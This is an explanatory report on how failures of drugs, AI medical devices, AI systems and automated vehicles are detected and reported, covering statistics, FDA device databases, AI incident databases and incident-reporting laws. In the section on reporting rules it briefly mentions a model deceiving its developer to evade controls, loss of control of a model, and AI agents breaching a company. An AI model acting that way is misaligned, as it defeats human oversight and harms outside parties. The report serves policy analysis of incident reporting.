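(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A deployer that has made 2,000 decisions with an AI system and not seen a certain kind of failure can rule out only rates above about 1.5 per 1,000. At that rate, a developer whose system makes a million decisions a year would have 1,500 such failures.

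The calculation also assumes that the deployer would recognise every failure. If it recognises one in ten, its 2,000 decisions provide only as much evidence as 200 would, and the bound rises to 1.5%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 100 of the 2,000 decisions concerned people over 80, finding no failures among them is compatible with a failure rate of 3%.

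The rule doesn't help with harms like heart attacks, which already occur regularly, so an observer has to judge whether their number has grown.

### Comparing reports without counting users

Drug regulators often have to look for unusual harms without knowing how many people took each drug. They get around this with disproportionality analysis, the same comparison of shares that produced the signals in the Yellow Card study. It starts from a table of four numbers, here with invented figures:

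| | Reports of heart attack | Reports of anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

If heart attacks make up 3% of the reports on drug X and 1% of the reports on other drugs, the proportional reporting ratio is 3% divided by 1%, or 3. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes one common rule, which flags a drug for investigation if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation.

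The number of users cancels out. If ten times as many people took drug X, both of its report counts would rise about tenfold and the share would stay at 3%. Underreporting also cancels out, but only if it affects every reaction equally. If doctors report a drug's rashes but never suspect it of causing heart attacks, the share of heart attacks will be too low. A ratio of 3 therefore doesn't mean that the drug triples the risk. Cutroneo and colleagues note that many published studies overstate their results in this way.

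They consider the method best suited to rare conditions that, when they occur, are often caused by a drug, such as the severe skin reaction Stevens-Johnson syndrome. For heart attacks and cancers, which are common even among people who don't take the drug, they recommend healthcare databases.

Patadia and colleagues applied a more cautious version of the ratio to reports on rofecoxib in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of drug reports. The first report naming rofecoxib as a suspect in a heart attack was entered in late 2003. The score passed the threshold of 2 only in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug, and peaked at 48.5 in 2008. Of 2,422 reports, 93% concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported after it.

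The score rose most steeply when it was too late to protect anyone. Patadia and colleagues attribute the surge to publicity and suggest that lawyers may have encouraged people to report. Late forwarding by national agencies might also explain some of it, since many reports entered the database in just two quarters, one in 2006 and one in 2008.

### An AI update and 500 deployers

An AI system can fail in the way rofecoxib did, by making a familiar kind of error slightly more often. Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, 2,000 at each of 500 deployers, and 2% of them are wrong. An update then raises the error rate to 2.4%. (All these figures are invented.)

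Error counts vary from year to year even when the system doesn't change. The standard deviation measures the typical size of that variation. For *n* independent decisions with error rate *p*, it is √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)), and about 95% of years fall within two standard deviations of the average.

| | Expected errors before | Expected errors after | Increase | Standard deviation before the update |
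|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deployer | 40 | 48 | 8 | 6.3 |
| All 500 together | 20,000 | 24,000 | 4,000 | 140 |

A single deployer could easily see eight extra errors by chance. If it compares this year's count with last year's, both counts vary, so the difference has a standard deviation of about 9. Nearly one deployer in five would see fewer errors in the year after the update than in the year before. In the pooled data, the increase is more than 28 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

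Six of the 500 deployers could find the problem by combining their results. Across their 12,000 decisions, they would expect 288 errors instead of 240, an increase of about three standard deviations.

They might not even need to share their counts. Suppose each deployer raises an alarm if it sees 53 errors or more, about two standard deviations above normal. In an ordinary year, about 13 of the 500 would raise an alarm by chance. After the update, about 125 would raise one. Each could reasonably dismiss its own alarm as a fluke, but anyone who knew the total would see that it was too high to be chance.

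Spontaneous reports are harder to interpret because their number also depends on how likely people are to report an error. If people report 6% of errors, as with drug reactions, the update raises the number of reports from 1,200 to 1,440. Reports would also rise to 1,440 if the number of errors stayed the same but people reported 7.2% of them.

The mix of reports can sometimes help distinguish an increase in errors from an increase in reporting. Suppose 60 of the original 1,200 reports, or 5%, concern misread dates of birth. If all the update's extra errors are of that kind, such reports rise to 300 out of 1,440, or 21%. If people are only more willing to report errors of every kind, they rise to 72, which is still 5%. This is disproportionality analysis applied to an AI system, and it has the same weaknesses. An update that increased every kind of error by the same proportion would leave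 the mix unchanged. A news story about misread dates of birth could produce the 21% without any new errors, much as publicity did for rofecoxib.

### Volume in one place, outcomes in another

Filling in the pooled row of the table requires knowing how many decisions the system made and which were wrong, and often no one knows both.

If the system runs on the developer's servers, the developer may hold all 1,000,000 inputs and outputs, and it knows the date of the update. But those records don't show whether borrowers repaid their loans. The lender finds that out over the following months, if it checks, but it has only 2,000 decisions and may not know that the developer changed anything. The lender also learns only which approved borrowers defaulted. Like CK's phone operator, it never learns whether the people it refused would have paid.

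Deployers could close this gap without handing over customers' files if each sent the developer, or an independent body, the version of the system, the number of decisions and the number of confirmed errors. Making the counts comparable would be harder. Before Patadia and colleagues could pool their health records, clinical experts had to reconcile how the different databases defined a heart attack. Lenders would have to agree on what counts as a wrong decision. Otherwise, a lender that started checking more carefully would look as if its system had got worse.

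Even a good pool can show that errors have risen but not that the update caused the rise, since a recession would also increase defaults at all 500 lenders. A developer could separate the two effects by giving the update first to a randomly chosen half of the deployers. Over a year, the expected number of errors would be 12,000 in the half with the update and 10,000 in the other half, with the same recession affecting both. Random assignment is also why APPROVe could reveal rofecoxib's risk with only 72 events, while the Boston admissions, with over 30,000, left so much doubt.

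### When one deployer is enough

A very large deployer may have both enough decisions to reveal such a failure and records of their outcomes. At 200,000 decisions a year, its expected errors would rise from 4,000 to 4,800, far more than the standard deviation of about 63. Kaiser Permanente was in this position with rofecoxib, because its records covered both the prescriptions and the heart attacks. But an organisation may not analyse the data it holds, and the published analysis appeared after the drug had left the market.

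A small deployer can also notice the problem if the extra errors fall on a small group. Suppose 100 of its 2,000 decisions concern applicants with foreign qualifications, and the update raises the error rate from 2% to 10% for them alone. The deployer's total rises from 40 errors to 48, which looks like chance. But errors within the group rise from 2 to 10, and the probability of 10 or more by chance is below one in 10,000.

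The deployer would have to look at that group separately, and it may not know in advance which group to choose. If it checks 20 groups a year and investigates every result that chance would produce one time in 20, it will investigate one false alarm a year on average. It could also divide people wrongly. Lenz and Knapp found that thalidomide did its damage between about the 27th and 40th day after conception, so sorting mothers by age or dose would have missed the most important difference, which was when in pregnancy they took the drug.

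People can spot other failures from a few cases because the background rate is close to zero. If a lender's system starts addressing refusal letters to the wrong people, two or three complaints are enough to reveal the problem, just as three babies with birth defects were enough for McBride to suspect thalidomide. For some tasks, the developer can also check the result itself. Code that doesn't run is wrong no matter who asked for it, so a developer that can run the code can see the outcomes of a large number of cases.

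## What medical device reports reveal and miss

The United States already pools failure reports from thousands of manufacturers, as well as from hospitals and patients, but only for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has kept these reports for decades in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). A growing number concern devices that use AI, such as software that analyses scans. The FDA has authorised at least 1,357 AI devices, twice as many as by the end of 2022, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026. For these devices, the manufacturer is the developer, the hospital is usually the deployer, and the patient is an affected person.

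### Who reports, and who noticed

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reporting rules. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again, so the law covers some near misses. They normally have 30 days to report, or five if the danger calls for urgent action. Importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals must also report, but hospitals only have to report deaths and serious injuries, not malfunctions. Patients, carers and individual doctors may report but don't have to.

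Manufacturers filed 241 (91%) of the 266 reports about machine-learning devices that reached MAUDE between January 2015 and October 2021. Hospitals and other facilities filed 11 (4%), and the other 14 (5%) were voluntary.

Those shares show who filed the report, which is often not the person who noticed the problem. In November 2018, for example, a woman phoned the maker of the Dario blood glucose monitor to say that her husband, a user, had died. The company filed a report, although the death turned out to be unrelated to the monitor. MAUDE can list both a relative's phone call and a fault found by the company's own engineers as manufacturer reports.

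*The Impact of COVID-19 on Medical Device Reporting and Investigation* cites a figure of as few as 0.5% of device errors reported in 1996, lower than the 6% reporting rate for drug reactions. But the FDA published its current reporting rules only in December 1995, so the figure is a poor guide to the system today.

More recent evidence comes from surveys of health professionals. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools studies in which about 45% of respondents had come across a device-related adverse event and about 17% had ever reported one. The results varied widely between studies. The percentages are also based on people rather than events, so someone who saw twenty problems and reported one counts as a reporter.

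### Late and undated reports

A manufacturer has 30 days to report an event to the FDA, starting when it learns of the event. US researchers examined 4,432,548 manufacturer reports from September 2019 to December 2022 and compared that start date with the date the FDA received each report. The results appear in a March 2025 BMJ Group press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

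| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown (date missing or invalid) | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The release's headline figure of more than 1.2 million missed deadlines includes every undated report. About 600,000 reports were demonstrably late, including 1,004 of the 13,587 reports of deaths. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices.

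In all these cases somebody had already noticed the event and told the manufacturer. The delay still matters for failures that become visible only across many reports, because a regulator watching monthly counts will miss a cluster if the manufacturer holds its reports for half a year. The researchers could not tell why companies reported late, or whether the delays harmed anyone.

The problem may be getting worse. According to a new study described in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026), the FDA let some companies send "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information, which left at least 12,000 adverse events uncounted. That number is small compared with the millions of reports in MAUDE, but it could be a large share of the events for the devices involved.

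### What the reports on AI devices describe

Only 25 of the 266 reports about AI devices from 2015 to 2021 mainly concerned an algorithm's error, such as an inaccurate heart measurement or an insulin dose that was too high. More typical complaints were that a scanner's arm moved without a command, a part overheated or a scan stopped halfway. One mammography machine accounted for 184 of the reports.

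Researchers who read all 266 also separated problems with the device from problems with how people used it.

| Main problem | Reports | Reports in which a patient came to harm |
|---|---|---|
| The device | 248 | 33 (13%) |
| Its use | 18 | 10 (56%) |

Problems with how devices were used were about four times as likely to involve harm. Part of that gap may come from what people choose to report. A scanner that moves by itself is worth reporting even if it hits nobody, but a user who misreads a result has little reason to tell anyone if no harm follows.

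Five of the reports on use came from people who had a heart attack while their home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm. The monitor could detect certain irregular rhythms but not heart attacks. The manufacturer pointed out that the label said so and classed the events as user error. One person had put off going to hospital because of the reading. These users could spot the contradiction because a hospital soon gave them the right diagnosis. If the monitor had missed an irregular rhythm that caused no symptoms, they would probably never have known.

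Babic and colleagues studied a larger set, 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 linked to AI devices that the FDA cleared in those years. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 of the reports and the Dario monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. They also report that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. But in their own table, the four most-reported types of device account for only 82%, so the comparison is doubtful.

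A product with many reports isn't necessarily dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that the two companies may simply be diligent about reporting, and many of the Dario reports describe user mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. A hospital monitoring platform called WAVE had only two reports, but both concerned emergency alerts that never reached the right staff.

Many of the 943 reports were also missing basic facts.

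| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(The counts in the paper give 65% rather than 73% for the second row, which is still well above the figure for all devices.) Because of these gaps, readers can't tell who noticed the failure or where. The location matters a great deal for AI because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly with another hospital's patients. Manufacturers often can't fill the gaps either. In one case, the manufacturer Dario wrote that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

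### Recalls of devices that nobody had reported

Recalls offer a partial check on the reports. A recall can be anything from a quick software update to removal from the market, and the manufacturer usually starts it.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the FDA authorised between November 1995 and August 2024. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices. Of these, 29 had no report in MAUDE, and 22 had no warning in either MAUDE or the European notices.

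A similar pattern appears among the 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. By November 2024, MAUDE held 489 reports on 36 of them (5.2%): 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of the 691 devices, some more than once, and 26 of those 40 had no reports in MAUDE.

In the set of 691 devices, manufacturers recalled 39% of those with reports and 4% of those without. But the group without reports was much larger and included most of the recalled devices, which a regulator that watched only MAUDE would have missed.

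Recalls and reports also seem to involve different faults. Healthcare Brew, a trade news outlet, describes a count of 182 recalls of 60 AI devices up to November 2024, 109 of them due to diagnostic or measurement errors. The US health department said it could not confirm the numbers. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues traced half of the recalls of devices authorised from 1997 to March 2024 to the design of the device or its software. By contrast, fewer than one in ten of the 266 reports from 2015 to 2021 mainly concerned an algorithm's error. The categories don't match exactly, and a faulty sensor can also cause a measurement error, but the difference is what we would expect if users report what visibly breaks while manufacturers find many of the wrong results themselves.

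The table lists the main counts of reports with their periods.

| AI devices covered | Period of the reports | Reports found in MAUDE |
|---|---|---|
| 25 devices confirmed to use machine learning | January 2015 to October 2021 | 266 |
| Devices cleared 2010 to 2023 (Babic and colleagues) | 2010 to 2023 | 943 |
| 691 devices cleared September 1995 to July 2023 | Up to November 2024 | 489 |
| 903 devices authorised November 1995 to August 2024 (Ren and colleagues) | Up to August 2024 | Total not given; 52 devices had at least one |
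| 1,357 devices on the FDA's list (Reuters) | 2021 to October 2025 | At least 1,401 |

The totals disagree partly because AI devices have no separate code in the FDA's data. Each team had to match reports to devices by name or clearance number and surely missed some reports, so "no report" in these studies means only that the researchers found none.

### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi helps surgeons see where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi, which had been on sale for about three years. Reuters found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before then, and has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. The reports from late 2021 to November 2025 describe injuries to at least 10 patients,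 most of them allegedly after the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments.

All of these reports are unconfirmed. Two patients who had strokes after a major artery was damaged have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation that went wrong. Integra sees "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI caused any injury.

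Reports rose steeply, from fewer than three a year to about 25, but they don't show how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi. The launch of the AI features could have increased its use, and news of injuries could have prompted more reports. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one event. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show that the AI was at fault.

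The people in the operating room could not easily have settled the question either. Surgeons rely on the system because they cannot see the instrument. One plaintiff's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". The plaintiff's stroke became apparent only after she had left the hospital. She and her doctors could see the injury, but tracing it to the software would require a record of where the system showed the instrument to be and a way to check that position.

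### Why few reports need not mean few failures

A wrong reading from a medical AI system often looks like a clinician's mistake. If software marks a scan as clear and a tumour turns up a year later, the patient may blame the radiologist who signed the report, or conclude that the tumour was too small to see. Even a thorough investigation can conclude that a person was at fault. In January 2019 a patient received a false negative result from HeartFlow, a service that uses software to assess blood flow to the heart, and later developed serious chest pain. HeartFlow investigated and attributed the error to one of its analysts, not the software.

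Outsiders can seldom check a manufacturer's conclusion about whether its device failed. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed event, and that some of the others were problems with how data was displayed. It declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case. Clinicians and patients may suspect that a monitor missed an event, but they need information held by the manufacturer to confirm it.

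The form itself is a second difficulty. It sorts events into malfunction, injury and death, and then by problem code. In reports on all devices from late April to late August 2026, the code for incorrect or imprecise results appears 156,996 times and the one for software problems 11,850 times, according to openFDA, the agency's public data service. In another 15,295 cases, the reporter chose a code meaning that no appropriate code was available. The code for incorrect results doesn't distinguish errors caused by a dirty sensor from those caused by a badly trained model.

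Some failures never produce an event that anyone could report. Babic and colleagues describe two:

- Concept drift is a change in the relationship between patients' characteristics and the condition that the model predicts.
- Covariate shift is a change in the mix of patients. A glucose monitor developed with obese younger men might lose accuracy when slimmer, older men use it.

In both cases the device does exactly what it did before, but its results gradually get worse, so no single reading shows when it failed.

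Probabilities raise the same problem. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease and the patient turns out not to have it, the software hasn't necessarily made an error, because this should happen one time in five. Suppose only 70% of the patients it rates at 80% have the disease. A doctor with 10 such patients would see seven cases on average instead of eight, which could easily be chance. As with the update that affected 500 deployers, the error is obvious only in pooled results, and no single patient's case would justify a report.

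Doctors may also stop using a tool that doesn't help them. Babic and colleagues give the hypothetical example of emergency staff who ignore triage software. Nobody gets hurt or files a report, so the next hospital to buy the software can't learn about the problem from MAUDE.

### The case that the devices are safe, or hardly used

A simpler explanation for the lack of reports is that most of these devices rarely hurt anyone. Many only assist a clinician, who can catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. AI devices have lower rates of reports and recalls than other devices cleared by the same route, such as surgical tools and implants. Software on its own can't overheat or hit a patient. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 2.1% of standalone AI software products, compared with 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware.

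Many of the devices may also see little use. The FDA's list records authorisations, not sales. In a hypothetical case where hospitals used a product 1,000 times a year and it seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, we would expect one such injury a decade. Newer products have had less time to accumulate reports, which may be why 2.0% of the AI devices cleared from 2021 onwards had any, compared with 7.1% of older ones.

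A device with no reports may be safe, unused or unwatched, and telling which requires knowing how often it was used and how many failures go unreported. Suppose a device had a million uses, no reports, and a reporting rate of 0.5%, the old estimate for 1996. Its lack of reports would be only as informative as 5,000 fully observed uses without a failure. By the rule of three, that would be consistent with up to 600 failures in the million uses.

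Manufacturers found faults in dozens of recalled devices for which researchers could find no report. Some of those manufacturers may have acted before any patient was harmed. But the lack of a recall is weak evidence that a device is safe, because a manufacturer can recall a device only for a fault that somebody has found. Gradual drift could escape both reports and recalls. To look for it, someone has to compare the model's results with what happened to patients, as a hospital can do with its own records.

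### A new database in 2026

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is meant to combine the agency's separate databases and publish reports in near real time. The FDA scheduled it to replace MAUDE in May. The law firm Morgan Lewis warned device companies in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that the new system would no longer support some of the country and event codes they had been using.

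The new dashboard may make it harder to see who reported a problem. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) examined the dashboard's 32.8 million drug reports on launch day. The dashboard attributed 48.8% of them to health professionals, a category that includes manufacturers' reports. If the FDA presents device reports the same way, readers could mistake manufacturers' reports for doctors' observations.

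The agency also has fewer specialists to examine what it receives. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the FDA's main unit for assessing imaging and diagnostic software were laid off or left in early 2025. A health department spokesperson said the FDA was applying the same rigorous standards as before and was still recruiting.

Publishing reports faster doesn't reveal failures that nobody reports. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also send the FDA an update every three months if they have significantly changed a model's training data or the conditions in which people use it. These updates wouldn't depend on anyone noticing an injury. But manufacturers can disclose only the changes they know about, and they may not know when a hospital's patient population changes.

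## Whose observations reach AI incident records

The United States has no equivalent of MAUDE for most AI systems. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a campaign by the Future Society, a nonprofit, for a national database where companies could report AI failures. For now, researchers rely mainly on public databases that draw most of their cases from the news.

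### How the databases find their cases

The best-known AI incident record is the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. It accepts any "alleged harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Anyone can submit a published report, and editors decide whether to add it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that a handful of submitters had each sent in hundreds of reports, while most had sent one. The most prolific submitters were current or former editors.

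The AI Incident Database held 1,597 incidents on 27 July 2026, according to *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026). By mid-November it had reached incident number 1828, although its numbering runs slightly ahead of the true total.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also draws on public reports and accepts submissions. In 2025, Richards and colleagues reported that both databases held hundreds of incidents. As Sidhu and colleagues note, AIAAIC's definition covers only an event that "becomes public", which excludes any failure known only inside a company.

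The third, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, automatically scans news articles, groups those about the same event and labels each event with an AI-written explanation. It listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. But its hazards that week included Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre parts, Norway's limits on new data centres and a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs. No AI system had failed in any of these, so the larger number doesn't mean the monitor catches ten times as many failures.

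### What gets into the news

A failure has to attract a journalist's attention before it reaches these databases, and the journalist usually has to be able to identify whose system failed. This is one source of the bias towards dramatic, English-language cases that Mengesha and colleagues describe. Of the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated 2019 to 2026, 398 have records that list only individuals or unspecified actors and no identifiable company.

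Many of the recorded harms are also deliberate. In *AI Incident Roundup*, the database's editor, Atherton (2026), sorted the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 by theme. Scams and impersonation accounted for 27, political influence for 25 and sexual imagery for 12, together 43% of the total. In most of these, the AI did what its user wanted and the harm came from the user. Only five of the 148 concerned jobs, pricing or the profiling of individuals, the group that would probably include a case like CK's refused phone contract.

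Atherton warns against reading such figures as rates of harm, because they partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards, which turned up a cluster of cases that had received little or no attention abroad. The cluster reflected this search rather than a sudden rise in AI incidents in Kosovo compared with its neighbours.

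Incidents can also be added years late. The database added a patient's stroke after surgery with the TruDi navigation system in May 2023 only in mid-2026, a few months after Reuters wrote about the system. The same batch included a June 2021 wrongful arrest in Maryland that allegedly followed a facial recognition match.

### What companies add to the record

The AI Incident Database has tried to get the companies' side. Since 2023 its editors have tagged official responses, meaning public statements in which a developer or deployer acknowledges an incident. Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents in the database on 10 March 2025, with their 4,743 associated reports. Only 48 incidents had anything tagged as a response, and only five of the tagged reports were official, proactive statements by the company responsible. (The paper gives the number of tagged reports as 163 in one place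 and 64 in another, but the first fits its statement that 97% of them did not qualify.)

The other tagged reports recorded the reactions of victims, parents and legislators, or a company's replies to questions. For example, when a hospital found that a sepsis prediction model made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could tailor it.

The official statements included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch, and a report from a security firm whose robot had run into a toddler in a shopping centre. The public already knew about these failures. According to the study, the companies promised to improve but did not say what they had learned or what they would change.

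Companies that both built and operated the system would have had the most evidence. They accounted for almost 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a tagged response.

Investors hear even less about AI incidents. US-listed companies must tell shareholders about events that a reasonable investor would consider important, a test known as materiality. Chincholikar and Chawla matched 307 incidents in the database to 21 listed companies. More than three quarters of the incidents were at Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft. They then searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that each company filed in the 12 months after each incident.

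| What the company's filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general warnings about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only 84 of the 278 general warnings covered both the technology and the type of harm in the incident. The researchers checked for missed disclosures by reading every relevant filing for 40 incidents they had classed as undisclosed, and found none. With a sample of 40, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%.

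The incidents that companies disclosed mostly involved large losses or formal legal action. Zillow, a property company, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its robotaxi business. The study detected no link between an incident's severity and whether companies disclosed it, but it could have missed a strong one because companies disclosed only two of 42 severe incidents and four of 215 limited ones.

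These results are not an underreporting rate like the 94% for drug reactions, because doctors are expected to report suspected reactions, whereas the companies had no general duty to report AI incidents to investors. The study does not suggest that any of them broke the law. The press had covered every incident in the sample, so a company that left one out of its filings probably knew about it and judged it immaterial. The sample did not include failures that only the company knew about.

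### How carmakers learn of crashes

Crash reports offer a more direct test of who notices a failure, because the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asks companies how they found out. Since 2021, its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The order covers driver assistance, where the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must stay attentive, and automated driving, where the system performs the whole task.

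Each report has a "source" field that records how the company first received notice. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) gives telematics (data the vehicle sends to the manufacturer), complaints and the police as examples of entries.

By 15 May 2022, companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance. The most common sources for these reports were telematics and complaints or claims, according to NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022). When NHTSA announced the first data, it listed telematics as the most common source overall. The second most common was consumer complaints for driver assistance and field reports for automated driving.

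These rankings combine companies that learn about crashes in very different ways. The Verge reported in June 2022 that Tesla had filed 273 crash reports, most of them based on telematics, while other companies had received only a handful of reports that way. Tesla automatically receives data from its cars showing when they crash and whether driver assistance was on. Many other manufacturers learn about a crash only if the owner contacts them, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. NHTSA therefore warns that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

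Ford collected data on how its BlueCruise driver assistance was performing, but it had not designed the system to transmit crash data. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, which cites federal crash investigators, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post. It learned of another in Philadelphia a month after that crash, when the investigators contacted the company.

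Even good telemetry misses some of the most important facts, such as whether anyone was hurt when an air bag went off. Of the 392 crashes, only 98 had a reported injury severity, and 11 of those 98 involved a serious injury or a death. The manufacturer may learn of a crash within minutes, but the driver, the police and hospital staff know what injuries it caused.

Robotaxi companies see far more because they usually operate their own vehicles, which carry many cameras and sensors. The order also requires them to report less severe crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reduces 3,773 automated driving filings to 2,668 distinct incidents on public roads. In the subset it used to test its method, a reasonable person would, or might, report about 27% of crashes to the police. An earlier insurance industry study put the share at about 22%. Most of the crashes in these filings would therefore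 never have appeared in police statistics.

The comparison with AI in general is close. A developer can monitor a chatbot on its own servers much as a company monitors a robotaxi, but a downloaded model running on a customer's computer is like a car without telemetry. A count of reports from the two would mostly measure how well the developer can observe each one. The NHTSA counts also can't show whose vehicles are safer, because companies don't have to tell the agency how far their vehicles travel, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out.

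### Who must report what

The main legal duties fall on developers.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | To whom, and how soon | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developer | Serious incidents | National regulator: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | Rules for stand-alone systems start on 2 December 2027 |
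| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developer | Serious incidents | EU AI Office, without undue delay | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them | The state, within 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
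| NHTSA's crash order | Named manufacturers and operators | Certain crashes with automation in use | NHTSA: 5 days for the most severe, monthly for others | In force |

The EU's definition of a serious incident, the broader of the two main ones, covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Illegal discrimination by a credit model could therefore qualify even if nobody was physically hurt.

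California's law is about catastrophes. Its definition of an incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, but only if these cause death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Such deception counts even if it harms no one, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

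The deadlines start only once somebody has noticed the incident. The EU's 15 days run from when the developer or deployer becomes aware of it, and California's run from its discovery. NHTSA requires a report only after a company receives notice of a crash, and doesn't require the company to investigate further.

### What falls outside the rules

Near misses are mostly exempt from reporting laws. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, California officials said that the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU. GovAI also points out that the public learned of recent agent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, breached firms and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions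 already had reporting laws.

Failures inside a developer can also go unrecorded. An internal failure that kills someone could meet California's definition, but most would harm nobody outside the company and wouldn't qualify. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these summaries cover what the company thinks might happen and need not list past failures.

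Deployers have no reporting duty under the California or New York laws. A bank that discovered its credit model was rejecting the wrong people would not have to report it under these laws. Article 26 of the EU AI Act does require deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the developer and the authorities, but that duty does not yet apply to stand-alone systems.

Members of the public may report but don't have to. Under Article 85 of the EU Act, anyone who believes somebody has broken its rules can complain to a national regulator. California's Office of Emergency Services must provide a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, and NHTSA accepts complaints about automated vehicles from any witness. These routes are most useful to people who already know an AI system was involved.

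### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on which data developers must keep, and follow-up to make sure developers fix the problem and share the lessons. Finally, it calls for more reliable "agent attribution", so that a company whose website is attacked by an AI agent could find out whose agent it was. This would help affected parties most, because they can see the attack but often can't tell where it came from.

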